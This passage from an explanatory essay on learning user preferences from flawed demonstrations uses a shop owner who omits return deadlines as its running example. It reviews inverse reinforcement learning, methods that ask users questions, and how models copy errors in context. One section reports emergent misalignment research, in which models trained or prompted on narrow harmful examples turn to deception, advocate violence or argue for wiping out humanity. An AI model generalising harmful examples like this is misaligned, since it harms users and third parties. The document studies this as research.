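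The effect was largest for planted preferences, but answers also left out critical information without saying so when the user had stated the preference or the model had inferred it. A short answer can still contain the critical fact, and someone who asks for short answers presumably still wants to hear about anything that could cost them money. If the shop's assistant saved "does not mention return deadlines" as a preference, it would probably also leave the deadline out of its reply to the fifth customer, without telling the owner or the customer.

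## What further evidence can reveal: rankings, other demonstrators and questions to the user

More emails without the return deadline would not show whether the shop owner wants it left out. The assistant could instead have the owner say which emails turned out well and which badly, look at how other shopkeepers answer similar customers, or ask the owner directly. Rankings and answers are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, and each method below needs its own assumption. Some of these assumptions are easier to accept than assuming that every email was the owner's best.

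### Learning from better and worse examples

Most IRL methods look for a reward function under which the demonstrator did well. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which looks for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Someone first ranks the demonstrations. A neural network then gives a reward to each moment of a demonstration, and training adjusts the network until higher-ranked demonstrations have higher total rewards. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 turns the totals of two demonstrations into the probability that the first is better than the second. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that maximizes the learned reward.

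Suppose three recordings, ranked from worst to best, show a simulated robot running one, two and three metres. A policy that copied the best one perfectly would run three metres, but a reward that rises with distance also explains the ranking, and a policy that maximises that reward will run as far as it can. Brown and colleagues used such recordings, some from robots that had barely learned to move. Their method, T-REX, often more than doubled the best demonstration's score, and it still worked when the ranking contained errors. It could also learn from a gradually improving beginner by treating later attempts as better. The smallest sets had only nine recordings, but each recording was 1,000 steps long, and the researchers cut them into thousands of pairs of excerpts.

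If the owner ranked the seven emails, the rude one would presumably come last, and T-REX would learn that rudeness is bad, whereas DITTO learns the opposite from the same email. However, extrapolation is riskier with emails than with running. In the running tasks, a faster robot was always better, but an owner who prefers three friendly phrases to two may not want ten. T-REX also couldn't learn about the deadline from the ranking, since none of the seven emails mentions it.

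Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, calculate how much comparisons between demonstrations can help. Each comparison rules out the reward functions that are inconsistent with it. If the comparisons were random and always correct, each would halve the remaining set, so seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of the candidates. Seven emails provide 21 pairs, but these are far from random, and the two emails in a pair never differ in whether they state the deadline.

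D-REX does not need a human ranking. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, makes the copy act at random more and more often, and assumes that the noisier versions are worse. T-REX then learns from this artificial ranking, treating features that become more common with noise as bad and features that noise does not affect as irrelevant. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily with added noise in more complex domains.

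For the shop owner, D-REX would correct one flaw and reinforce the other. A copy of the owner is rude in one email out of seven, while choosing at random between polite and rude would make half the emails rude. Adding noise therefore makes rudeness more common, so D-REX infers that rudeness is bad. But the copy never mentions the deadline, while random choice would include it in half the emails. Noise makes mentions of the deadline more common too, so D-REX infers that they are also bad. The method reinforces whatever the demonstrator does more often than chance, which helps only if the demonstrator is right more often than chance.

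### What the guarantees leave open

Brown, Goo and Niekum prove that a learner will outperform its demonstrations under certain conditions. For single replies, the condition is

G > δ + 2ε

G is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy, ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any reply, and δ is how much the learned policy differs from the best one. A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet because it makes G larger.

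Suppose a reply is worth 1 to the owner if it states the deadline and 0 if it doesn't. The owner always leaves the deadline out, so G is 1, and the guarantee requires the learned reward to be wrong by less than 0.5. A learner that concludes from the omissions that stating the deadline is worth 0 is wrong by 1. So the guarantee holds only if the learner already mostly understands what the owner wants.

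Shaikh and colleagues adapted this theorem for DITTO, as their Lemma 3.1. Let J(π) be a policy's average reward minus a penalty, α times its KL divergence from the frozen copy π_ref. The policy that maximises J under the user's true reward is π*, and the policy that DITTO learns is π̂. DITTO beats the demonstrations if

J(π*) − (average reward of the demonstrations) > α KL(π̂‖π*) − α KL(π̂‖π_ref)

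Roughly, the demonstrations must leave room for improvement and the learned policy must be close enough to the best one. But the proof rests on an exact identity:

average reward of π̂ = J(π*) − α KL(π̂‖π*) + α KL(π̂‖π_ref)

Substituting this into the condition gives the statement that π̂ has a higher average reward than the demonstrations, so the condition is equivalent to the conclusion. The lemma describes what DITTO would have to achieve but doesn't prove that its training achieves it.

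The lemma is also hard to reconcile with DITTO's other assumption, that no policy has a higher average reward than the user's own. Under that assumption, DITTO can outperform the user's demonstrations only if they happen to be worse than the user's average. If the user makes mistakes, DITTO has more room to improve on them, but the labels that favour every demonstration may be wrong, and the lemma does not show how wrong labels affect π̂.

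Both papers by Brown and co-workers cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that an algorithm can outperform its demonstrator if it knows in advance which features raise the reward and which lower it. For the shop, the algorithm would need to know already that customers should hear about the deadline, which the emails don't reveal.

### One constraint for each imperfect demonstrator

A ranking requires someone who can tell good work from bad. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead require a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. If demonstrator k falls short of the best possible average reward by at most ε_k, the true reward function r must satisfy

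(best average reward under r) − (demonstrator k's average reward under r) ≤ ε_k

The learner keeps only the reward functions that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The learner doesn't need a model of how people make mistakes.

Let v be how much more a reply is worth with the deadline than without it, from −1 to 1. One shopkeeper always leaves the deadline out and loses at most 0.8 by doing so, so v is at most 0.8. Another always includes it and loses at most 0.1, so v is at least −0.1. Most values between these limits favour including the deadline. If 900 shopkeepers left it out, all with the same limit of 0.8, the range would not change, whereas in pooled data they would outvote the rest.

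The learner must still pick one reward function from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the one that best separates the average demonstrator from a baseline policy known to be much worse, such as an untrained language model. This step can bring back the majority's mistake. Suppose 900 of 1,000 shopkeepers omit the deadline and the untrained model mentions it half the time. The demonstrators then mention it less often than the baseline, so the learner picks the lowest value in the range, −0.1. If the untrained model never mentioned deadlines, the learner would pick 0.8. The method relies on the baseline being worse in the relevant respect, but an untrained model might mention deadlines more often than the demonstrators do.

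Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves a traveller to another square. Demonstrators who did not know about a portal moved as if it were not there. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how far the truly best policy fell short of the highest score possible under that function, so 0 is ideal. In Case 1, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In Case 2, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one.

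| Setting | Demonstrators | Kim and colleagues' method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: increasingly skilled | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Case 1: increasingly skilled | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Case 2: each knows one portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Case 2: each knows one portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Case 2 is more interesting because no demonstrator was close to optimal. At each portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators did not know what to do. Maximum entropy gives high rewards to common behaviour, so it learned the majority's mistakes and barely improved. With Kim and colleagues' method, one demonstrator who handles a portal well can rule out reward functions that the other 19 would allow.

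The error is provably small in two cases. The first is when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are tight. The second is when, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator is close to their limit and would exceed it under that function. The second case doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, but together their knowledge must cover the whole task.

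A language-model experiment used the same idea on arithmetic problems, which had to be solved by calling five tools, such as ones for addition and division. Each of up to five demonstrators knew one tool and made dummy calls to the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained scoring model scored a correct response above a nearly correct one. With their method, the rate averaged 0.702 and rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. With maximum entropy, it averaged 0.323, worse than the 0.5 that a model would get by scoring every response equally. Kim and colleagues did not go on to train a model to write good responses.

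Imperfect demonstrators can also show how much a mistake matters. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume one perfect expert and several weaker ones whose maximum shortfall is known. In their simplest example, the perfect expert picks action A₁ and a weaker one picks A₂. The perfect expert's choice shows only that A₁ is at least as good as A₂. If the weaker expert is known to lose at most 0.2, A₁ is better by no more than 0.2.

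Weaker experts are most informative when they act differently from the best one but do nearly as well. Suppose the shop's best employee always states the deadline in emails, and a colleague who never does is known to be almost as good. Then stating the deadline can't matter much. We would learn nothing more from a colleague who wrote the same emails as the best employee, or from one whose performance could be arbitrarily bad.

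### Treating one user as several demonstrators

Both methods require the demonstrators to share a goal, but different users often have different goals. Suppose one owner always includes the deadline and another always leaves it out, both on purpose, and the learner assumes that each loses at most 0.1. It will conclude that v lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and so that both owners hardly care about the deadline, even if their preferences are strong and opposite.

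The limits are a second obstacle. If the learner assumes that the forgetful owner makes no mistakes, it has to conclude that v is at most 0, and no further data can correct that conclusion. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown and suggest starting with loose ones, then tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Seven emails leave hardly any separate data, and if those emails also omit the deadline, they won't show that the limit has become too tight.

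One way around the first obstacle is to treat a single user's different days or tasks as separate demonstrators. The owner presumably wants the same things from an email in the morning and at the end of a long day, even if the morning emails are better written. The learner could set a tight limit for the morning emails and a loose one for the evening emails, so that the rude email would rule out very little.

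Evidence from different tasks may help more, since people often remember something in one place and forget it in another. Perhaps the owner omits the deadline from emails but states it on a sign by the till. Like the travellers in Case 2, the owner would then know something in one place that they don't know in another. And if two customers asked how long they had to return something, the answers could show whether the owner was forgetting the deadline or hiding it. With a forgetting rate of 80% and β = 2, the four omissions favoured hiding by about 1.3 to 1. If a secretive owner is as unlikely to answer "30 days" as to make any other choice against their wishes, two such answers would shift the odds to about 42 to 1 in favour of forgetting. The evidence would be weaker if secretive owners also tended to tell the truth when asked directly.

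This approach also has limits. Splitting seven emails among three "demonstrators" gives each two or three, whereas Kim and colleagues recorded 100 journeys per demonstrator in the grid. An owner who wrongly believes that every receipt shows the deadline may omit it from every email, so no task would expose the mistake.

A user's goal may also change with the circumstances. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Kate, who usually likes Coke but prefers tea when she is sleepy. A learner that assumed sleepiness only made her choices less reliable would keep bringing her Coke. The assistant may have to ask whether tiredness changes what a person wants or only how well they pursue it.

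### Asking before acting and listening afterwards

Liang and colleagues' method, PAHF, uses both questions and corrections. The assistant keeps written notes about each user and looks for relevant ones when it gets a request. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks the user a question before acting. If the user objects to the result, the assistant revises its notes.

The researchers tested this with language models playing the users, 40 in household tasks and 20 in online shopping. The users had deliberately unusual preferences, so the assistant could not succeed by guessing what most people like. After a learning period, the assistant took a test with no feedback. The users' preferences then changed, and the assistant had another learning period and test. The table shows the percentage of test tasks it got right.

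| Assistant | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

The second household test was probably easier, since the assistant with no memory improved on it. Comparisons within a column are therefore safer than comparisons across a row. Corrections helped more than questions in every column. Questions mainly prevented early mistakes, because an assistant that learns only from corrections has to get something wrong first.

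After the household preferences changed, the assistant that could only ask questions did worse than the one with no memory. It was confident in its notes about the old preferences, so requests no longer seemed ambiguous and it rarely asked anything. Liang and colleagues prove that an assistant that can only ask questions can keep making mistakes for as long as it runs, while one that updates after its first error makes at most about one mistake per change.

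The shop assistant could have the same problem even if the owner's preferences never change. Suppose a wrong decision about the deadline carries a regret of 2, as in the earlier calculation, and the assistant is unsure whether the owner wants the deadline included. If it allows only for random mistakes, the four omissions leave a probability of about 0.03% that the owner wants the deadline in. The expected regret from leaving it out is then only 0.0007 per email, and a question hardly seems worth the owner's time. If the assistant allows for an 80% forgetting rate, the expected regret is about 0.87 per email. Asking therefore looks about 1,300 times more valuable under the better model of human error, although that model still leaves the owner's preference uncertain.

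Corrections have a different weakness, because users can correct only what they notice. Liang and colleagues' simulated users responded whenever the assistant made a wrong choice, and in the shopping tasks a program named the exact feature that made a product unacceptable. A real owner might not notice that a draft lacks the deadline, and PAHF would then leave its notes unchanged, much as CIPHER does.

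### When the answers are wrong

How much a question helps depends on how reliable the answer is. Two recent methods that ask users to choose between replies treat wrong answers very differently.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) assumes that users never answer wrongly. Its method, USERALIGN, generates a fixed pool of replies and represents each one as a list of numbers. It asks the user to choose between the reply that seems best so far and the one that might beat it by the widest margin. After each answer, it discards every reward function that disagrees with it. It stops when no remaining reward function scores another reply much higher than the current favourite.

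Pădurean and colleagues argue that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session about one task. They tested the method with 960 people, some following their own tastes and others playing a described character. The table shows how often people preferred the selected result to the model's standard one. The comparison method asked about randomly chosen pairs and allowed for wrong answers.

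| Task | Number of questions | USERALIGN | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, own tastes | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food advice, own tastes | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Food advice, playing a character | 10 | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Images, own tastes | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |
| Images, playing a character | 20 | 90.0% | 81.5% |

The assumption can work well enough with real people, at least for recipes. The advantage over random pairs was smaller when people followed their own tastes, and for images it was within the margin of error. People may answer less consistently about themselves than about a briefly described character, although their tastes are also more varied.

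A single wrong answer eliminates the true reward function. If a user chooses correctly 88% of the time, like an owner with β = 2, the probability that ten answers are all correct is only 28%. USERALIGN usually cannot detect the error. In the food task, it chose among 20 replies, each described by 64 numbers. With so many numbers, some reward function will fit almost any set of answers, unless they form a cycle, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

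If the answers contradict each other, USERALIGN falls back on the single reward function that fits them best. No reply beats the current favourite under that function, so the stopping rule applies at once and the method asks no more questions, even though a contradiction would seem to be a good reason to ask more.

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows for wrong choices by the user. The method writes two replies at a time, one that follows its current estimate of the user's preferences and one that explores where that estimate is less certain. The user picks one, and the method refits its reward model to all the choices so far. No choice rules anything out completely, so later choices can outweigh a mistake.

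To test this, Qu and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user with a simple preference, such as concise replies, and reversed some of its answers at random over 100 rounds. A separate model scored the results.

| Share of answers reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.656 |
| 10% | 0.656 |
| 30% | 0.649 |
| 50% | 0.610 |
| 70% | 0.553 |
| 90% | 0.493 |
| Untrained reward model | 0.451 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that T-POP tolerates moderate noise, but the lower rows make this tolerance hard to interpret. When half the answers are reversed at random, they contain no information about what the user wants, yet T-POP kept more than three quarters of its improvement over the untrained reward model. Even with 90% reversed, it scored higher than the untrained model. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the user's answers, and the small drop at 30% may partly reflect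 how little the answers mattered.

When Qu and colleagues concentrated the reversals in the first or middle third of the rounds, the score was slightly lower than when they spread them evenly. Reversals concentrated in the last third did no harm. A user who answers fewer than ten questions will make any errors in the early rounds.

More importantly, a false belief causes systematic errors, not random ones. If one question in ten concerns returns, an owner who is wrong about the receipts might answer 10% of all questions wrongly. T-POP's score did not fall at that error rate, but every answer about the deadline would be wrong. Repeating a question helps with slips. If each answer were right 88% of the time, the majority of three would be right 96% of the time, but the mistaken owner would give the same wrong answer all three times.

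### Would a question settle the shop owner's case?

The assistant could show the owner two drafts that are identical except that one includes the sentence "You have 30 days to return your purchase." The assistant should highlight the difference, because an owner who tends to forget deadlines won't forget this one if they notice it in the draft. At β = 2, one choice between the drafts shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4. In the model with an 80% forgetting rate, a shift that large would take about 30 further omissions.

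This would probably reveal what the forgetful owner wants, but not what an owner with a false belief wants. An owner who thinks the deadline is on every receipt might choose the shorter draft, and an assistant that recorded only the choice would again take a mistake for a preference. Asking about the result the owner wants, such as whether customers should know they have 30 days, is less likely to mislead the assistant. The table gives plausible answers from each kind of owner.

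| Owner | "Should replies mention the deadline?" | "Should customers know they have 30 days?" | "Your receipts don't show the deadline. Should I add it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks it is on the receipts | No, they already know | Yes | Yes |
| Does not mind | Either way | Probably yes | Either way |
| Wants customers to miss it | No, it makes the email too long | Yes, of course | No, or a reluctant yes |

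The second question identifies the mistaken owner's goal, but a secretive owner can easily give the same answer. The third is more informative because it removes a possible excuse. If 90% of mistaken owners and 30% of secretive ones would say yes, a yes favours the innocent explanation by 3 to 1, and a no favours the secretive one by 7 to 1. These percentages are invented, and they would change if secretive owners realised what the assistant was trying to find out. USERALIGN assumes that this never happens, and T-POP's random reversals don't imitate it.

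The assistant also needs to know that the receipts lack the deadline, which it could learn by asking to see one. Otherwise, "they already know" sounds like a good reason to leave the sentence out, and the assistant has no reason to ask the third question. The wording also matters because Pilli and Nallur found a bias towards existing arrangements. If the assistant asked, "You usually leave this out. Should I continue?", an owner who had never thought about it could say yes.

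Even an insincere answer can be useful. If a secretive owner says yes to avoid looking dishonest, the assistant has permission to include the deadline, whatever the owner's motive. The owner might then delete the sentence about the deadline from the drafts. Unlike an omission, a deletion is hard to explain by forgetting, because the sentence was there to read. If the owner deletes it after learning that the receipts don't show the deadline, the false belief that they do can't explain the deletion either. An owner who sends the drafts unchanged gives weaker evidence, since they may not have read them.

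## How language models copy and extend flawed or harmful examples

The shop assistant may have to write to the fifth customer before the owner has answered any questions. The simplest method is to paste the owner's emails into the prompt. If those emails contain a flaw, the language model may repeat it in similar emails, and may also behave worse on unrelated tasks.

### Copying as a late step in the computation

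Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) observe in *Overthinking the Truth* that a model given an inexperienced programmer's buggy code picks up both what the programmer is trying to build and the pattern of the programmer's errors. To study this, they gave models text to classify, along with examples whose labels were all wrong. The errors were consistent (every positive statement might be labeled "negative"), so they resemble a systematic bias more than a series of slips.

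GPT-J, an open model from 2021, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 wrongly labeled examples than with 40 correctly labeled ones. The gap was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 points when half of them were right. When a task had more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples indicated, so it was copying the error and not just making random mistakes.

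A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each revising the output of the one before. Halawi and colleagues read off a provisional answer after each layer. In GPT-J, right and wrong examples led to similar accuracy until about layer 13 of 28. Between layers 13 and 14, the accuracies diverged on all but two datasets, and accuracy with wrong examples fell from then on. Stopping after layer 16 raised average accuracy with wrong examples from 37% to 48% and lowered it by less than two percentage points with right ones.

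Part of the cause was a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text into the current calculation. If the examples label every vegetable "sport" and the next item is "beet", certain heads in the model's later layers draw on the earlier vegetable examples and make "sport" more likely. When Halawi and colleagues removed five such heads, about 1% of the total, the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples shrank by 38.9% on average. Removing five random heads barely helped. Most of the gap remained, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

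Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found the same late drop in Llama 2 and Llama 3 and used it to build a safeguard. One of their examples is a busy nurse who accidentally marks a non-urgent case as urgent. Their system answers from the first layer at which the model's confidence reaches a set threshold. If no layer reaches it, the system gives the answer the model would have given without any examples. They set the threshold using cases with known answers, so that bad examples lower accuracy by no more than a chosen amount on average.

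This would be hard to apply to the shop owner's emails, which have no answer key for setting the threshold. The fallback would be a generic reply, which would be polite but would not sound like the owner. The reply also could not state the 30-day deadline unless the model had the shop's rules from another source.

### What newer models do with wrong examples

Stronger models still repeat errors. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro puzzles about shapes. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the conversation included earlier wrong answers attributed to the model. It fell by similar amounts on programming problems, but the researchers tested each model only on problems it had already failed once. In three smaller models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10%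 to 42% after one earlier mistake and by 24% to 62% after five. A model's ability to solve a problem on its own hardly predicted whether it would resist the error.

In these tests, the wrong answer addressed the same question the model then had to answer, whereas the owner's emails answer other customers. The results therefore apply more directly to a long working session. If the assistant drafts a reply without the deadline and the owner accepts it, the draft stays in the conversation as the assistant's own earlier work. On controversial topics, the models that Nam and colleagues tested reversed their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user expressed it.

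Examples can have unwanted effects even when nothing is wrong with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different responses in 50 attempts at a typical user's question, but only about eight when shown the same sample response five times. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that correctly labelled film reviews built on negation ("I can't say this film is wonderful") made models less accurate on ordinary reviews. Similarly, if most of the owner's emails concern damaged parcels, the assistant might start apologising to customers who changed their minds.

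Reasoning before answering sometimes helps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes on long tasks when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models are no better. Qwen3 models did not show this effect when allowed to reason first. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could also reason in Nam and colleagues' tests, still followed wrong answers. Reasoning should help most where the model can check the answer, which it cannot do with the owner's emails.

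Nam and colleagues also trained small models on conversations with deliberate mistakes, rewarding them for answering correctly anyway. When conversations contained mistakes, accuracy was 43% to 60% higher than after ordinary training of the same type. This method again requires questions with known answers. A model trained to disregard whatever the user supplies would also be poor at personalization.

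Models pick up some flaws from examples more easily than others. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), eight correct examples raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 69.5% to 79.3%. Examples with reversed labels lowered accuracy, but small models did not learn to apply the reversed rule. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that a model needs substantially more examples to adopt reversed labels than to take on a persona. A model may therefore pick up a curt manner from a few emails more easily than a claim that contradicts its training.

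Training on the examples may reduce that resistance. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models learned reversed labels much better than models given them only in a prompt. A method that changes the weights, as DITTO does, could therefore teach a model an error that it would not learn from a prompt.

Another problem with the missing deadline is that all the emails share this flaw. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) showed small models eight labelled examples and then a description of a dog. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 42% of the time when seven of the labels were "cat" and one was "dog", but never when all eight were "cat". In a small Llama model, the right answer could almost always be read from the middle layers, but the later layers overrode it. Liu attributes this to the models treating the labels they have seen as the full list of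 possible answers.

If something similar happens with emails, a single reply that states the deadline could have far more influence than its share of the examples would suggest. Whether it does is quite uncertain, because these models were small and had no chat training, and choosing a one-word label is much simpler than writing an email.

### When a narrow flaw spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and co-workers reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then recommended violence and argued for wiping out humanity in reply to questions unrelated to programming (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

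Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the unpopular-tastes dataset, in which the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. The result for tastes should worry anyone who personalizes models by training, since unusual tastes are much of what personalization is supposed to capture.

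How far the behaviour spreads depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, had the lowest averages, although the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 but reached 0.425 for deception.

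In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, at least, the content of the training answers mattered much more than further training itself. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. Further training could still contribute to misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that a model may forget some of its safety training when it learns something new, and notes that even harmless data can weaken alignment somewhat.

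*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests one explanation, similar to inverse reinforcement learning, in which models infer general properties of whatever process produced their training examples. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how training on insecure code shifts a model towards malicious or sarcastic characters, because such code is more typical of them than of a competent assistant. If this is right, the model in effect treats the errors as a sign of bad character, though they could equally have come from an inexperienced programmer.

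Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. For 12 combinations of model and training data, they used the model's internal representations from before training to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. The more a question differed, the less the trained model misbehaved, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average even though the content stayed the same. A complete change of character should not depend so much on topic and format, though a partial one might, since people also show different sides of themselves in different settings.

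If Li and colleagues are right, an assistant trained on rude emails to customers should be ruder when writing to suppliers than when suggesting a recipe. But when they instead put eight harmful examples in a prompt, without changing the model's weights, misbehaviour showed no general tendency to fade as questions became less similar to the examples.

### The same answers as examples and as documents

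Prompting can therefore spread bad behaviour too. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens. The researchers showed a model eight harmful answers, such as reckless financial advice, either as examples of the assistant's own replies, with the next reply left for the model to write, or as excerpts from documents to consult. The text of the answers was the same in both cases. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them unrelated to the harmful advice. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of eight answers on finance and ten on extreme sports.

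The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged coherent but misaligned. The rows for Gemini on finance and sports come from the ten sets, and the others come from smaller tests with a single set. The false beliefs were not harmful.

| Model | Content of the eight answers | Shown as examples | Shown as documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Risky financial advice | 30.6 | 0.6 |
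| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reckless sports advice | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | False beliefs | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | Risky financial advice | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Risky financial advice | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Financial advice, false beliefs | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gap on Gemini appeared in all ten sets for both topics, and it was still 27 to 30 points on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. People who judged 320 of the answers without knowing how the model had seen the advice found about the same gap.

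The zeros in the last row are less certain because each is based on only 32 answers. A model that misbehaved 9% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing 32 good answers in a row. The zeros therefore rule out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not one as large as Kimi's.

Liu and colleagues then varied the presentation and found that misalignment spread only when the content was harmful and the model was asked to continue the behaviour. A question-and-answer layout was not enough, since the misalignment rate was zero when the same pairs were labelled as bad examples. When the researchers kept the document format but asked Gemini to carry on in the same manner, 54% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Safe documents of the same length, with the same request, produced no misaligned answers.

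The apparent source of the answers also affected Grok, which continued the harmful pattern much more often when they appeared as its own earlier replies than when they appeared to come from a software tool. Gemini showed no such difference.

### From eight harmful answers to a user's emails

In few-shot personalization, a model continues a user's behaviour, and harmful content spread under that same condition. Using only a few examples may also increase the risk. In one test on Gemini with financial advice, about 40% of answers were misaligned after two, four or eight examples, but only 8% after 64. The test used a single set of examples, so something other than their number may have caused the decline.

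However, Liu and colleagues deliberately chose eight harmful examples, whereas most users' emails are mostly fine. A further test was a little closer to the ordinary case. The researchers built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents, and a search system picked eight for each question. For finance questions, about a quarter of the chosen documents were harmful. When the researchers asked Gemini to continue in the same manner, 18.8% of its finance answers were unsafe, compared with 1.0% when it treated the documents as evidence. On the 64 broader questions, only 7 of 256 answers (2.7%) were coherent and misaligned, and the difference from the evidence condition was not statistically significant. With the same request and eight harmful documents, the rate had been 66%.

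Safe examples may therefore be better at keeping misalignment from spreading to unrelated questions than at limiting copying on the same topic. The evidence is limited, since a much smaller check with sports documents found 11 misaligned answers out of 22.

The shop owner's flaws are also much milder. An email that leaves out a deadline looks like any other short email, so it gives a model little reason to behave badly elsewhere. The likely harm is that the assistant will leave out the deadline again. One rude reply among seven is a clearer example of bad behavior, but nobody has tested whether a single lapse like that makes a model behave badly in other ways. The false beliefs in the table are the most relevant result for ordinary mistakes, because they show that examples can cause wider misalignment without containing harmful advice. But all eight of those examples were false, and a user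 who is wrong about receipts may be right about everything else.

Presenting the owner's emails as documents would probably reduce both effects, but it would also discourage the assistant from imitating the friendly tone, which the owner wants. The evidence condition worked because the model did not imitate what it read. A developer could instead have a model describe the owner's style, as CIPHER and PROSE do, and pass only the description to the assistant. This is no safer if the description includes the flaw. When Liu and colleagues replaced the financial examples with a description of a misaligned character, 69% of Gemini's answers were misaligned, more than with the examples themselves. But the owner could read the description and delete the flaw.

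## When the user's real preference is harmful

An owner who wants customers to miss the return deadline could read the assistant's description, see "does not mention return deadlines", and leave it in because it is correct. The assistant would then have inferred the owner's preference correctly, and would help make customers lose their refunds.

### Harm to customers and harm to the owner

The secretive owner harms third parties, in this case customers. They have no say in what the assistant learns, and their losses may not lower the owner's reward.

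A different owner might refund every late return, even after a year, because they find arguing with customers so unpleasant. They know the shop loses money every month but prefer that to a quarrel. The harm falls on the person who has the preference. An assistant that enforced the deadline anyway would be paternalistic, because it would override the owner's judgement about their own affairs.

The rude email is a different case because the owner wanted to send it at the time but later regretted it. It was a mistake by Ludwig and colleagues' definition, so an assistant that doesn't copy the rudeness is still acting in the owner's interest.

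Real cases can be harder to classify. The secretive owner may lose business to bad reviews, and might give up the tactic after adding up the losses. Reflection also has limits as a test, because people's wishes adapt to their surroundings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses preferences that people form in oppressive or addictive environments, which may be no better informed than the ones they replaced. An owner who has spent 20 years in a trade where everybody hides deadlines could think about the practice for a week and see nothing wrong with it.

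### Why better inference does not solve the problem

Suppose 1,000 shops send emails that never mention the deadline. At 700 of them the owner forgets it, and at 300 the owner hides it. An assistant that cannot tell the two groups apart, and gives equal weight to pleasing each owner, should include the deadline in every shop's emails. That annoys 300 owners, but every customer learns the deadline. An assistant that infers every owner's preference correctly pleases all 1,000 owners, but it leaves the deadline out at 300 shops and so moves the loss from those owners to their customers.

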